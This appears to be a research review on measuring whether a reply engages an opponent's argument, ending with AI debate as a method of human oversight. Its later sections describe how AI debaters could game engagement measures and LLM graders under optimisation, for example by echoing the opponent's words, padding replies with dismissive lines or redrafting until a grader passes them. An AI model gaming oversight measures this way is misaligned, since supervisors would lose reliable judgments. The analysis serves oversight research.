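Adults also defended their arguments against attack much more often than teenagers did. Felton and Kuhn counted a rebuttal whenever a speaker criticized a partner's counterargument. Adults averaged 5.0 rebuttals and teenagers 1.1. Adult conversations lasted about 15 minutes and teenage ones about 10, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

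Counter-C includes bad criticisms and criticisms of side remarks, which inflates the figure of one fifth. The figure may also leave out replies to arguments made minutes earlier, because the labels mostly concern the immediately preceding utterance. Some cases are also close calls. In one exchange, a speaker objects that executing a killer doesn't bring the victim back, and the partner replies that it stops the killer from killing again. The coders counted this as a criticism. The reply is responsive because it accepts the premise and denies that execution achieves nothing, but another coder could reasonably have called it a new argument for execution.

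### Ability and habit

Children can criticise an argument long before they do so regularly. *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025), a review of research on how these skills develop, describes an experiment by Köymen and colleagues in which pairs of preschoolers had to help a girl walking to school in the rain. One box held an umbrella and the other held boots. The researchers secretly told one child that the umbrella was broken and that the boots had polka dots. Five-year-olds could already tell a relevant objection from an irrelevant one. They objected that the umbrella was broken when their partner suggested it, but didn't mention the dots when their partner suggested the boots.

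Yet according to the same review, children rarely criticise an opponent's position unprompted before early or middle adolescence, at least in classrooms and experiments. The subject probably explains part of the gap, since a broken umbrella is easier to think about than capital punishment. Live conversation is also demanding, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Kuhn and Udell (2007) asked seventh- and eighth-graders, outside any conversation, to choose the better of two arguments, one supporting a position and the other attacking the opposing one, the students seldom chose the attack. Kuhn and Udell concluded that young adolescents mostly don't realise that arguing includes criticising the other side. Kuhn and Modrek, in *Do reasoning limitations undermine discourse?*, consider whether errors in individual reasoning also help to explain why people argue past one another.

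Practice helps people answer each other's arguments. In an earlier study, Kuhn and Udell (2003) gave eighth-graders 16 sessions of training in argument over 12 weeks. *Argumentative Reasoning* reports that these pupils were then less likely than an untrained group to only justify their own position, and more likely to criticise their opponent's statements. They also offered more alternatives to the opponent's claims. Other programmes produced more counterargument and rebuttal in as little as five weeks.

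Longer programmes have had similar effects. One that started with pupils aged 11 or 12 and ran for three years led to more direct criticism of opponents' claims. Such programmes take a lot of time. In *Assessment of a Three-Year Argument Skill Development Curriculum*, 56 pupils took part twice a week throughout grades six to eight. Training did less to improve the more elaborate tactics that adults use, such as leading an opponent step by step into an inconsistency.

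Given these results, it is risky to conclude that people who rarely criticize others' arguments are unable to do so. A person may be able to find the flaw in an argument but still spend the whole conversation explaining their own view.

### Shared words in public debates

Labelling every utterance by hand is slow, so *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) tracks by computer the words each side used. It covers 108 Intelligence Squared debates held in the United States between 2006 and 2015, in which teams of two or three experts argued for or against a motion. Each speaker gives a seven-minute introduction, a discussion of about half an hour follows, and then each speaker has two minutes to conclude. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins.

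The method takes a side's *talking points* from the introductions, before the teams have had a chance to respond to each other. It looks for words that one team uses much more than the other. If side X uses a word *a* times in *m* words and side Y uses it *b* times in *n* words, then apart from some smoothing to handle rare words, the score is

$$z=\frac{\log\dfrac{a}{m-a}-\log\dfrac{b}{n-b}}{\sqrt{\dfrac1a+\dfrac1b}}.$$

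The top of the fraction measures how lopsided the usage is, and the bottom lowers the scores of rarely used words. If X and Y each speak 1,000 words, a word that X uses 20 times and Y uses twice scores about 3.1, while a word that X uses twice and Y uses once scores 0.6. The 20 highest-scoring words become X's talking points, and the 20 lowest become Y's. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the talking points for the motion included "debt" and "boomer", and those against included "volunteer" and "economy".

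Coverage is then a simple fraction. If *W*<sub>Y</sub> is the set of Y's talking points, X's *opponent-coverage* in round *r* is

$$f_r(X,Y)=\frac{\text{words from } W_Y \text{ that X uses in round } r}{\text{all content words that X uses in round } r}.$$

*Self-coverage*, *f<sub>r</sub>*(X, X), is the fraction of X's content words in the discussion that are X's own talking points. If X speaks 2,000 content words, including 60 of its own talking points and 30 of Y's, its self-coverage is 3% and its opponent-coverage is 1.5%.

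In the discussion round, the teams still used their own talking points more than their opponents'. But self-coverage fell sharply from the introductions and opponent-coverage rose, so the experts took up some of their opponents' points. Self-coverage fell slightly more for eventual winners, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.08). Winners also moved further from both sides' combined opening points (p = 0.05). Zhang and colleagues don't report that winners had higher opponent-coverage.

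Winners and losers differed more clearly in how they used words that first came up during the discussion. The researchers called a new word a *discussion point* if the other side then used it at least twice. About 3% of new words, or ten per debate, met this definition. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did (p < 0.01). A statistical model using all these measures predicted the winner in 63% of debates, or 65% when it could select the most useful ones. Predictions based on the number of words and turns on each side were no better than chance.

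Debaters can use an opponent's word without answering the opponent's argument. Three annotators checked 50 discussion points by hand and found that opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. Another 4 cases were unclear, and 13 weren't really shared points, often because the two sides used the same word for different ideas. The paper reports that opponents challenged 78% of valid points, but 26 of the 37 valid points is 70%, or 79% if the unclear cases are also left out. Across all 50, shared vocabulary indicated a challenge only about half the time.

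Debaters can challenge an opponent's point and still misstate it. In the millennials debate, one speaker argued that young people have a great advantage in social media because they understand it as "digital natives". An opponent replied that people from Generation X founded the companies involved, and that it was inaccurate to call millennials the only such generation. Nobody in the quoted passage had called them the only one. The reply has some bearing on whether millennials have an advantage, but it mainly answers a stronger claim, so it is at least a mild straw man. It appears in the paper as an example of a team challenging its opponents' point, and that team won the debate.

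The correlation with winning could arise because engaging with opponents persuades audiences, or because a team with a better case finds more to attack. *CIG* (2026) later annotated ten debates from the same series to measure how much information each contribution adds, so it doesn't test whether winners engage more.

### Counterargument and refutation on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors argue about articles on attached discussion pages. De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos (2022), in *How to disagree well*, labelled 213 of these disputes, containing 3,865 contributions. They started from Paul Graham's ranking of ways to disagree and added categories for repetition and changes of subject. Their bottom levels cover insults, attacks on credibility, derailment and complaints about how someone is arguing. The upper half runs as follows:

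- Level 4: stating a position, or repeating an argument.
- Level 5, *counterargument*: contradicting the opponent with new reasoning or evidence that doesn't directly address their argument.
- Level 6, *refutation*: responding directly to the argument and explaining why it is mistaken.
- Level 7: refuting the central point.

Separate labels cover cooperative moves, such as asking questions or suggesting a compromise.

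Counterargument was the most common label, with 996 uses, or about 26% of contributions. Refutation was much rarer. The test set for a classifier had 44 refutations at levels 6 and 7 and 137 contributions about coordinating edits. The full dataset had 972 contributions about coordinating edits, so if the test set is typical, there are around 300 refutations in total, or one for every three counterarguments. The classifier missed all 44 refutations in the test set, often labelling them as counterarguments.

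This looks like the reverse of what Felton and Kuhn found. The adults in their study criticised the partner's statement about eleven times as often as they disagreed and offered an alternative. Some of the difference may be real, because adults talking face to face hear one short statement at a time, whereas an editor may be replying to several paragraphs. But much of it probably comes from the coding, since level 6 requires an explanation of the mistake, while Counter-C accepts any critique.

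*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), a study of a related site, falls between the two. Researchers coded 21 controversial threads on Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. Editors challenged an opinion with a counterexample in 33% of posts and with an alternative in 14%. In another 8%, they disagreed without giving a reason, usually by voting. The researchers counted similar cases and site rules as counterexamples, so a counterexample did not necessarily expose a flaw in the argument itself.

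*Argument Collapse* (2026) uses a stricter definition of rebuttal when labelling paragraphs. It counts a paragraph that points out flaws in a rival view as support for the writer's own case, unless the writer treats that view as a counterargument to defeat. This rule would exclude many criticisms from the count of rebuttals, so a rebuttal rate means little without the coding instructions used to produce it.

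The Wikipedia labels are also less reliable than the death-penalty ones. In three pilot rounds, a professional annotator and one of the authors reached kappas of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.55, and the annotator then labelled the main set alone. One difficulty was deciding what "the central point" of a long thread is. De Kock and colleagues chose the central point of the contribution the editor was answering, so an editor can reach level 7 by refuting a side remark in the thread.

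#### Refutation and how disputes end

The disputes came from a collection described in *I Beg to Differ* (2021), which records whether editors asked a volunteer to mediate. About half the labelled disputes escalated in this way. Those with a higher average level of rebuttal escalated slightly less often, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.19 or −0.24, depending on how the researchers calculated the average). Because the average covers all the levels, from insults upwards, the correlation can't show whether refuting an argument works better than answering it with a different one.

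Disputes that avoid mediation can also end without anyone properly answering the argument. One dispute was about whether an article should say "a herb" or "an herb". An editor said that site policy forbids changing an established style of English without consensus. Another answered that the same policy favours the style the article used first, which was "a herb". The first editor never disputed which came first, told the other to stop wasting time, and eventually left them to do as they liked. When nobody else joined in, the second editor changed it to "a herb".

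Rudeness is a poor guide to whether a reply has substance. Attacks on credibility, which include calling an argument ridiculous, appeared more often with counterarguments than alone. Refutations (level 6) and personal attacks occurred together about 9% more often than chance would predict, though refutations of the central point did so about 25% less often. The quality of replies from the same editor also varied a lot. Among editors who contributed more than once, the median gap between a person's best and worst reply was four levels.

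*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) later used these annotated disputes to predict escalation. Because it reused the labels, it can't show whether new annotators would find refutation equally rare.

### The 2023 Munk debate on AI risk

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which well-known speakers argue over a motion. In June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. Afterwards an analyst who agreed with Tegmark and Bengio listed five ways in which the sides had talked past each other. They are easier to compare when sorted by the kinds of reply in the previous section:

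| What the debaters did | Classification | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Differed on whether a "threat" takes future precautions into account | Shift of meaning | A real disagreement remains about whether the precautions will work |
| Argued about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and whether language models will lead to it | Reply to a different question | It attacks a premise if the other side relied on an early date |
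| Used wording that made their own side sound good and the other bad | No reply to any argument | Real arguments usually came with it |
| Argued about which policies would be good | Reply to a different question | A bad policy can't show that the danger is unreal |
| Argued that existential risk distracts from present harms | Reply to a different question | It assumes that the risk is small, which was the point at issue |

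LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio argued that people needed to acknowledge the threat to solve it. The analyst compared this to fire in a modern city. An outside observer may say fire isn't much of a threat, but the fire chief, whose work makes that true, has to treat it as serious.

Chalmers's method of numbered substitutes helps here:

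- *threat₁*: something that could cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented it
- *threat₂*: something with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe despite the efforts people will make

LeCun could accept that AI is a threat₁ and deny that it is a threat₂. But the debaters would still disagree without the word "threat", because Tegmark and Bengio weren't confident that the efforts would succeed. LeCun thought he knew, at least in outline, how to build human-level AI that stays under control, and the analyst thought LeCun's approach would fail. The crux between them seems to be whether such a method exists. The analyst considered the confusion over "threat" minor.

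The argument about dates is harder to classify. The motion set no deadline, so showing that dangerous AI is far off doesn't refute it. A meteor due to hit the Earth in a hundred years would still be an existential threat. But if Tegmark and Bengio argued that AI is a threat because it may overtake people within twenty years, then Mitchell attacked one of their premises when she said that this won't happen in the foreseeable future. The analyst complained that Bengio nearly conceded that the danger depends on an early date, a concession that would have made Mitchell's reply decisive if she was right.

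Tegmark and Bengio also faced opponents who disagreed with each other. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in five to twenty years, though by methods other than language models, while Mitchell doubted that there would be anything to control. Tegmark and Bengio would therefore have needed separate replies, to Mitchell about dates and to LeCun about control.

Other viewers thought one side had argued better, though they disagreed about which. One supporter of the motion thought Tegmark and Bengio had given reasons for concern, while Mitchell had relied on the failure of earlier predictions about AI and dismissed opposing views as ungrounded speculation. A sceptic about AI doom found Tegmark the weakest speaker, saying he relied too much on speculation and authority and barely responded to his opponents in his rebuttals. The sceptic rated Bengio best, said LeCun had made his case well,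 and thought Mitchell was poor at answering other people's arguments.

On these readings, the two sides may have understood each other well enough, but one of them lacked evidence. That explanation fits the argument about dates better than the argument about policy or distraction. If Mitchell attacked a premise her opponents really used, the question is whether she had good grounds for her prediction. But evidence about misinformation or bias, however strong, could not show that AI poses no existential threat. The two criticisms can both be fair because they apply to different parts of the debate.

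The audience vote isn't enough to decide between them. Support for the motion fell from about 67% to about 63%, but the voting page failed for some people. A shift this small could also happen without either side being more persuasive. If 12% of each camp switched sides, the majority would lose eight points and gain four, a net drop of four. Zhang and colleagues identified winners by a similar change in votes, so some of those winners may also have benefited from starting with less support, although undecided voters complicate the arithmetic in those debates.

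### Trained, paid and artificial debaters

These rates describe how speakers use their remarks, but a supervisor wants to know how many arguments get an answer. The two can differ widely. If Alice makes two arguments and Bob uses two of his ten remarks to refute them, only 20% of his remarks are criticisms, but he has answered both arguments. If she makes ten arguments and he uses all ten remarks to criticise the weakest one, 100% of his remarks are criticisms, but he has answered only one argument.

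The rates also don't measure *d*, the chance that an opponent's reply addresses the flaw in a flawed argument. Estimating *d* requires arguments whose flaws researchers already know, and neither the coders of the death-penalty conversations nor the annotator of the Wikipedia disputes checked replies against a list of known flaws.

Trained debaters probably clash more than untrained ones, judging by the effect of practice on schoolchildren. *Conch* (2025), which presents software for visualising competitive debates, offers slight evidence of this. A debating coach used the software to examine a debate on whether housing is a guaranteed right, and found that each side had mostly developed its own arguments, with few direct clashes. She thought this was unusual, and on looking further found that the two sides had defined the motion differently. The expert speakers in the Munk debate had a similar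 problem with the word "threat". Skill at rebuttal may not help much if debaters disagree about the question, so an oversight debate with two fixed answers has an advantage, provided both sides read the answers the same way.

Pay and competition change what a debater is trying to do. The students discussing the death penalty were supposed to look for a consensus, and the Wikipedia editors wanted to change an article. The Intelligence Squared speakers were trying to win over an audience, which is closest to debating before a judge, but the only measure available for them is a count of words. A debater whose pay depends on the verdict has reason to attack the opponent's argument if the judge rewards that, but to ignore it if a confident speech impresses the judge more.

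The human rates aren't even a rough estimate for AI debaters. A model can reread the whole transcript before each reply, which removes one reason for missing a point, and its habits depend on what its training rewarded. But the gap between ability and habit in children suggests that researchers need to examine the replies a model gives in actual debates. A model that finds flaws when asked to criticise an argument may still neglect them when its task is to defend an answer.

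## Measuring from text whether a reply engages

Most of the human rates above came from hand labelling, which is too slow to use on AI debaters. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, needed six months to get expert ratings for 2,246 short classroom exchanges, and training an AI debater produces far more text. Researchers have therefore tried using programs, but these mostly detect features that tend to accompany a responsive reply, such as shared vocabulary or an opposing stance. A debater can include those features without answering the argument.

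### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is the share of a statement's words that reappear in the reply. Before counting, a program removes punctuation and function words such as "the", and trims endings so that "lorry" matches "lorries". If eight of the statement's words remain and the reply repeats six of them, the overlap is 75%.

Demszky and colleagues tested this on exchanges from mathematics lessons for American fourth and fifth graders. Each exchange paired a pupil's remark of at least five words with the teacher's next remark. Three trained raters judged the teacher's *uptake*, the degree to which a turn builds on what the previous speaker said, as low, medium or high. The raters didn't agree very well. Each rater's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with those of the other two, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

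Overlap had a correlation of 0.523 with the averaged ratings, higher than eight other measures of similarity. These included neural models that compare the meaning of whole sentences, such as Sentence-BERT (0.390). Measures that penalised teachers for adding their own words also correlated less well with the ratings.

Repetition is a useful measure of engagement in a classroom because teachers often repeat a pupil's idea before building on it. But in a debate, someone can quote the opponent at length and then change the subject. The measure also misses replies that use different words. Bob's remark that a barge struck a pier in June answers Alice's claim that nothing has changed since March, but shares no content words with it.

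### Telling a real reply from a random one

To measure more than repetition, Demszky and colleagues asked how easily someone could tell the real reply from one taken from another conversation. If nobody could, the speaker can't have been building on what was just said.

They trained a classifier to make this distinction, starting from BERT, a small language model released in 2018. Given a statement *s* and a candidate reply *t*, the classifier outputs *f*(*t*, *s*), its estimate of the probability that *t* really followed *s*. They trained it on 259,000 real pairs from lessons, online tutoring and telephone conversations, and for each pair they added three wrong replies drawn at random from the same dataset. This training requires transcripts but no human ratings.

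The score comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{pJSD}(t,s)=\log 2+\tfrac12\Big(\log f(t,s)+\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1-f(T',s)\big)\Big).$$

Here *T*′ is a random reply and 𝔼 is the average over many of them. The first term in the bracket is high when the classifier accepts the real reply, and the second is high when it rejects random ones. A classifier that can't tell real replies from random ones outputs 0.5 every time, which gives a score of 0. One that is always certain and right gives a score of log 2, or about 0.69. If the classifier outputs 0.2 for each random reply, a real reply scores about 0.53 when the classifier outputs 0.9 for it and about −0.02 when it outputs 0.3.

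(The paper prints a minus sign in front of the half. That must be a slip, because it would give guessing a higher score than certainty. It doesn't affect the results, since the researchers used *f*(*t*, *s*) itself as the score. The second term is the same for every reply to a given statement anyway.)

The correlation with the human ratings was 0.540, a statistically significant improvement on 0.523 but a tiny one for such a complex method. There may not have been much room to improve, because when all 13 raters judged the same 70 exchanges, their agreement was only 0.539, though the two kinds of figure aren't strictly comparable. Training on human labels hasn't solved the problem either. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) reports an F1 score of 0.688 for a classifier of high uptake. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are right, with *recall*, the share of true cases that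 get flagged, and its maximum is 1.

The classifier improves on word overlap more clearly by giving higher scores for answering a question or asking the pupil to elaborate, even when the teacher repeats little of what the pupil said. In written one-to-one tutoring, its scores weakly predicted student satisfaction, while word overlap didn't. In whole-class lessons, overlap predicted teaching quality slightly better than the classifier did. AI debates are also written, so the tutoring result is probably the better guide.

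Both measures underrated some subtler replies. When a pupil pointed out that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, the teacher agreed, thanked the pupil and corrected the calculation. The human raters put this reply in the top quarter for uptake, but both measures put it in the bottom quarter. The equivalent in a debate is conceding a mistake, which a judge would want to know about.

For debate, the choice of wrong replies is a bigger problem. Suppose Bob ignores Alice's load test and says that heavy lorries would ruin the village. A classifier could tell his reply from a random remark in a mathematics lesson by topic alone. To prevent this, it would have to learn from wrong replies taken from other debates about the same bridge. Even then it would measure uptake, and Bob could get a high score by warmly agreeing with Alice.

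### Labelling attacks and supports

Another family of models is designed to detect when one statement opposes another. Each model takes a pair of statements, usually with some surrounding text, and outputs a label such as "attack" or "support". Human annotators supply the correct labels.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks of this general kind from 33 older datasets and tests eleven language models on them. In four of the tasks, the model must decide whether one statement attacks or supports another. Scores average F1 over the possible labels, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, did best at analysing the structure of arguments, scoring 0.597 when its prompt included four worked examples. That figure averages the attack-and-support tasks with others, such as splitting a text into separate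 claims, so it isn't an accuracy for attack labels. Newer models may well do better.

Oversight debaters have to defend opposing answers, so almost everything Bob says will oppose Alice's conclusion, including his complaint that the bridge has no railings. Even from a perfect label for the whole reply, a supervisor would learn little more than which side Bob is on.

Comparing the reply with each premise separately is more useful. The reply about the barge attacks "Nothing has changed since" but not "What holds 50 tonnes holds 40". But this approach has trouble with undercuts. When Bob points out that the test load stood still, he contradicts none of Alice's premises as she stated them, so a program that checks them one at a time could easily report no attack unless somebody first writes out the unstated step in her argument.

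Straw men are even harder to detect. In one of the *ArgBench* tasks, models sort sentences into thirteen kinds of fallacy, one of which is attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position. In a detailed comparison of three models, the best score on this task was 0.514. The models are given only the sentence, not what the opponent said, so although they can learn what straw men tend to sound like, they can't check whether a particular sentence distorts the opponent's position.

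### Asking a language model to grade the reply

A more flexible method is to give a language model the exchange and a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and ask it for a score. The 2025 Touché competition tested this. Some entries were systems that argued against a simulated user in replies of at most 60 words, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 arguments. Others tried to grade those replies.

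One criterion in Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025*, "Relation", requires a reply to be coherent with the conversation and to express a stance contrary to the user's. Human experts applied this yes-or-no test to the replies in 20 randomly chosen debates, and the organisers compared the automatic graders' judgements with the experts'.

The published results look good until one sees the baseline. As Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*, report, the best graders had an F1 of 0.90 on Relation. A program that answered "yes" every time had 0.87, because 78% of the replies met the criterion. The precision and recall figures make it possible to work out roughly what each grader did with the good and bad replies in every hundred:

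| Grader | Good replies passed (of 78) | Bad replies passed (of 22) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 78 | 22 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 17 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 14 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Small Llama 3 model, prompted in stages | 59 | 9 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 passed about three quarters of the bad replies. The small Llama model caught the most bad replies, but it also rejected a quarter of the good ones, and its F1 score is lower than that of a program that always answers "yes". Yet a pass from the Llama model multiplies the odds that a reply is good by about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and exactly 1 for the "always yes" program. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 debates, but F1 is clearly a poor way to choose a grader whose job is to catch evasion.

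The graders' instructions may explain part of this. Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025), who entered the GPT, Gemini and Claude graders, published the rubric in *DS@GT at Touché*. The graders judge whether the counter-argument is directly relevant and responds specifically to the main issues or claims, but the rubric contains no explicit requirement that the reply take the opposite side.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché*, a later analysis by two of the same researchers (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), includes a case where this seems to matter. The simulated user argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue back. It replied that photographs alone might not be conclusive, but that navigation and the stars show that the Earth is a spheroid. All six graders passed the reply on every criterion, but the human annotators failed it on all of them because it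 argues for the user's own side.

The human labels are odd too. The annotators failed the reply on clarity, among other criteria, even though it is clear. They seem to have marked it down on every criterion because it took the wrong side.

Taking the majority verdict of several models helps less than one might hope. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that the two Claude graders' scores had an average correlation of 0.84, and the two GPT graders' scores 0.77. Agreement among the six large models didn't reliably track the official human-based results. Models with similar training probably share blind spots, so six of them provide much less evidence than six independent graders would.

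Even a grader who applied the Relation criterion perfectly would pass many replies that talk past the opponent, because the criterion doesn't cover whether a reply addresses the opponent's reasons. In a conversation about lorries on a bridge, for example, "Heavy lorries would ruin the village" would pass because it is coherent with the conversation and argues the other side. CLEF's *Touché* programme for 2026 has provided no opportunity to tighten the criterion, since it has a task on detecting fallacies but none on debating.

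#### "Relevance" in *ArgBench*

A criterion's name can also mislead. Ajjour and colleagues had people rate counterarguments written by four language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Countering" meant taking the opposite stance. "Relevance" sounds like responsiveness, but it meant covering the evidence and key phrases the model had received along with the argument.

Their sample item shows how much these can differ. The original post argues that quoting constitutional amendments doesn't settle what the law *should* be. The supplied evidence is about bad faith, and includes a hypochondriac, the Catholic Church's view of heretics and Jean-Paul Sartre. A reply that answered the post directly would score badly on relevance, while one that mentioned Sartre would score well. The sample reply opposes the post but doesn't answer it, because it mostly insists that the amendments are the law of the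 land, which the post had already granted.

Three people gave these ratings, so the ratings don't show whether a language model could apply the criterion. *ArgBench* automatically scores generated arguments by how similar they are in meaning to a reference answer. This would penalise Bob for a good objection that the reference writer hadn't thought of.

### Charting which arguments were answered

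Judges in competitive debating have a method that is, in principle, better than any of these. They keep a chart called a *flow*, with a column for each speech and a row for each argument. When a speaker answers an argument, the judge writes the answer in the next column of that row. An empty cell marks a dropped argument.

The obvious score is the share of rows with an answer in them, but that treats every argument as equally important. If Alice has one strong argument and two feeble ones, Bob could answer the feeble ones and score 67%. So each row needs a weight:

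$$C=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,a_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is how much argument *j* matters, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the reply attacks something the argument depends on and 0 if it doesn't. Premises that support the conclusion only together share a row, and reasons that support it separately each get their own row.

We can weight each argument by how much a judge's estimate drops when we delete it. Suppose Alice says, "In a test in March, the bridge held 50 tonnes. Nothing has changed since. What holds 50 tonnes holds 40. So the bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries. Its designers rated it for 60 tonnes. It looks sturdy." A judge who reads the whole speech thinks the bridge is 90% likely to be safe. The estimate falls to 66% if we delete the load test alone, 76% if we delete the designers' rating alone, and 88% if we delete the remark about its looks alone. These are drops of 24, 14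 and 2 points. Dividing each by their total of 40 gives weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

Now compare two replies from Bob:

- **Typing error:** "The report saying that the bridge held 50 tonnes in the March test, and so is safe for 40-tonne lorries, contains a typing error."
- **Barge:** "A barge struck a pier in June, and the designers assumed sound piers."

Alice's speech has 16 different content words: *test, March, bridge, held, 50, tonnes, changed, holds, 40, safe, lorries, designers, rated, 60, looks* and *sturdy*. The first reply repeats nine of them, and the second repeats only *designers*.

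| | Weight | Typing error | Barge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load test | 0.60 | Not answered | Answered: the bridge may have changed |
| Designers' rating | 0.35 | Not answered | Answered: it assumed an undamaged bridge |
| Looks sturdy | 0.05 | Not answered | Not answered |
| **Weighted coverage** | | **0** | **0.95** |
| **Word overlap** | | **9/16 = 56%** | **1/16 = 6%** |

The surface reply scores much higher on overlap but zero on coverage. Weighting also limits the credit for a weak man reply, which answers only the weakest argument. If Bob says only that plenty of sturdy-looking bridges have collapsed, he has answered one of three arguments, but his weighted coverage is 0.05.

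Deleting one argument at a time gives misleading weights when two arguments are redundant. If Alice also had an equally convincing load test from April, removing either test alone might not change the judge's mind, and both would get a weight of zero. A fix is to remove the arguments one after another in every possible order and average the drop each one causes. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Calculating it takes much more work, because even five arguments can be removed in 120 orders.

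A more serious weakness is that somebody has to decide what goes in the chart. The calculation above assumes that the judge knows the typing error is harmless. A judge who records it as an answer to the load test will give Bob 0.60, and if the error turns "30 tonnes" into "50 tonnes", that judge is right. The judge still faces the hard question of whether a reply bears on an argument, but the flow breaks it into smaller questions that are easier to check and to argue about.

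If a program fills in the chart, it first has to separate each speech into its arguments, which adds another source of error. *ArgBench* tests this step on text from web discussions, and the best model scored 0.27 even after training on the task. The test is strict because it accepts only exact matches, but errors at this step would carry into every later cell of the chart.

Debaters could game the flow too. Bob can write one dismissive sentence for every row ("the designers' rating proves nothing") and hope each counts as an answer. If a poorly informed judge sets the weights, they measure what impresses that judge, which may be how sturdy the bridge looks. Experts should probably set the weights when the goal is to test a measure.

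### Swapping the opponent's speech

A debater who hasn't listened gives a speech that would fit any opponent. This suggests a *substitution test*, which replaces the opponent's speech with a different one defending the same answer to the same question and checks whether the reply still fits.

One way to run the test is to show a rater Bob's reply with four speeches for Alice's side, only one of which Bob had heard. The rater then picks which speech Bob was answering. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so if raters do no better than that over many debates, the replies aren't specific to what the opponent argued. A language model could do the rating cheaply.

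The substitution test is a proposal, but it closely resembles a task in *Out of the Echo Chamber* (2020). In that study, debaters listened to a four-minute speech and immediately recorded one opposing it, with instructions to engage with its arguments. Annotators then heard or read a speech and had to pick the response to it from a list of candidates. The substitution test instead fixes the reply and varies the speech. Wrong replies in the uptake score can come from conversations about other subjects, whereas the substitution test keeps the question and the side the same, so the topic doesn't reveal which speech the reply answers.

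Suppose the substitute speech argues that identical bridges in four other towns carry 40-tonne lorries every day. Bob's remark about the village fits both speeches equally well, so the test marks it as unresponsive. His remark that the test load was stationary makes sense only as a reply to the original speech, so it passes. So far, these are the results a supervisor would want.

But a reply about the typing error also fits only the original speech, because the substitute doesn't mention a test report. A surface reply can be specific about a detail that doesn't matter. The best reply Bob could give, that the bridge collapsed this morning, would score badly because it fits any speech on Alice's side. The test detects prepared speeches, but it needs to be used together with something like weighted coverage.

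This measure would also be easy to cheat. Bob could begin with "Alice relies on a test in March" and then give a speech he wrote beforehand. Removing quotations and summaries of the opponent before the rater sees the reply would help, although a careful debater could still scatter smaller clues through the reply.

Double consultancy would be a useful check on the test, because its advisers never see each other's arguments. Raters should therefore do no better than chance at matching the advisers' speeches. If they do better, the test is measuring something other than engagement. If debaters' rebuttals are no easier to match than the advisers' speeches, that would be good evidence that the debaters are arguing past each other.

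### What oversight would need from a measure

Researchers have mostly tested overlap and uptake scores against human judgments of ordinary conversation. Supervising AI debaters is harder, partly because a supervisor cares most about the rare reply that sounds responsive but isn't. Researchers who propose a measure for this purpose should therefore report how many such replies it passes, alongside the result for a program that passes every reply.

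A measure of engagement should also work on arguments with known flaws. Researchers could plant an error in an otherwise sound argument, then collect replies that expose the error and equally fluent replies that attack a harmless part of the argument. A useful measure has to score the replies that expose the error higher. General ratings of relevance can't show whether it does, because a rater who hasn't spotted the error may prefer a reply that misses it.

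The measure must also remain valid under *optimisation*, when debaters learn to score well on it. People respond to such scores too. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) describes an online programming course in which teachers who saw feedback on their uptake went on to take up more of what their students said. That is a good outcome if the teachers are trying to teach better. But if repeating the opponent's words earns a debater the same reward as real engagement, the debater has no reason to prefer engagement.

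A little optimisation is enough to ruin a weak measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about 65% of the replies that failed Touché's Relation criterion. If a debater could see the grade and rewrite a bad reply, and each draft had an independent 65% chance of passing, about 96% of bad replies would pass within three drafts (1 − 0.35³). Real drafts wouldn't be independent, but training involves far more than three attempts.

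A correlation with human ratings measured before training isn't enough. Researchers would have to train debaters against the measure, take the replies that now score highest, and ask people who can't see the scores whether those replies answer the argument. If the ratings haven't risen along with the scores, the debaters have learned to raise their scores without answering the argument better. It would also be sensible to keep a second measure only for checking, since debaters get no direct reward for raising a score that isn't used in training.

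## How well debaters in oversight experiments answer each other

Debaters in oversight experiments sometimes ignore each other's arguments, but the main studies don't establish how often. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both examined the debates their judges got wrong. The debater with the right answer had failed to respond properly to the opponent in 21% and 26% of these, respectively. Such failures make up about 3% of all the debates judged, which is a minimum because neither team checked the debates judges got right. Newer studies of AI debate mostly measure other things, such as whether models repeat themselves or change their minds.

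### Skilled people arguing about a hidden story

In Michael and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, 12 of the 19 participants were debate-team members with at least a year of competitive experience. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, then took turns from the second round on. The judge could comment or ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop, on average after 2.7 rounds. Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

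The researchers then read every debate and consultancy that had ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often giving one case several labels. The "honest" debater is the one with the right answer. The percentages are consistent with 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case accounts for about four percentage points.
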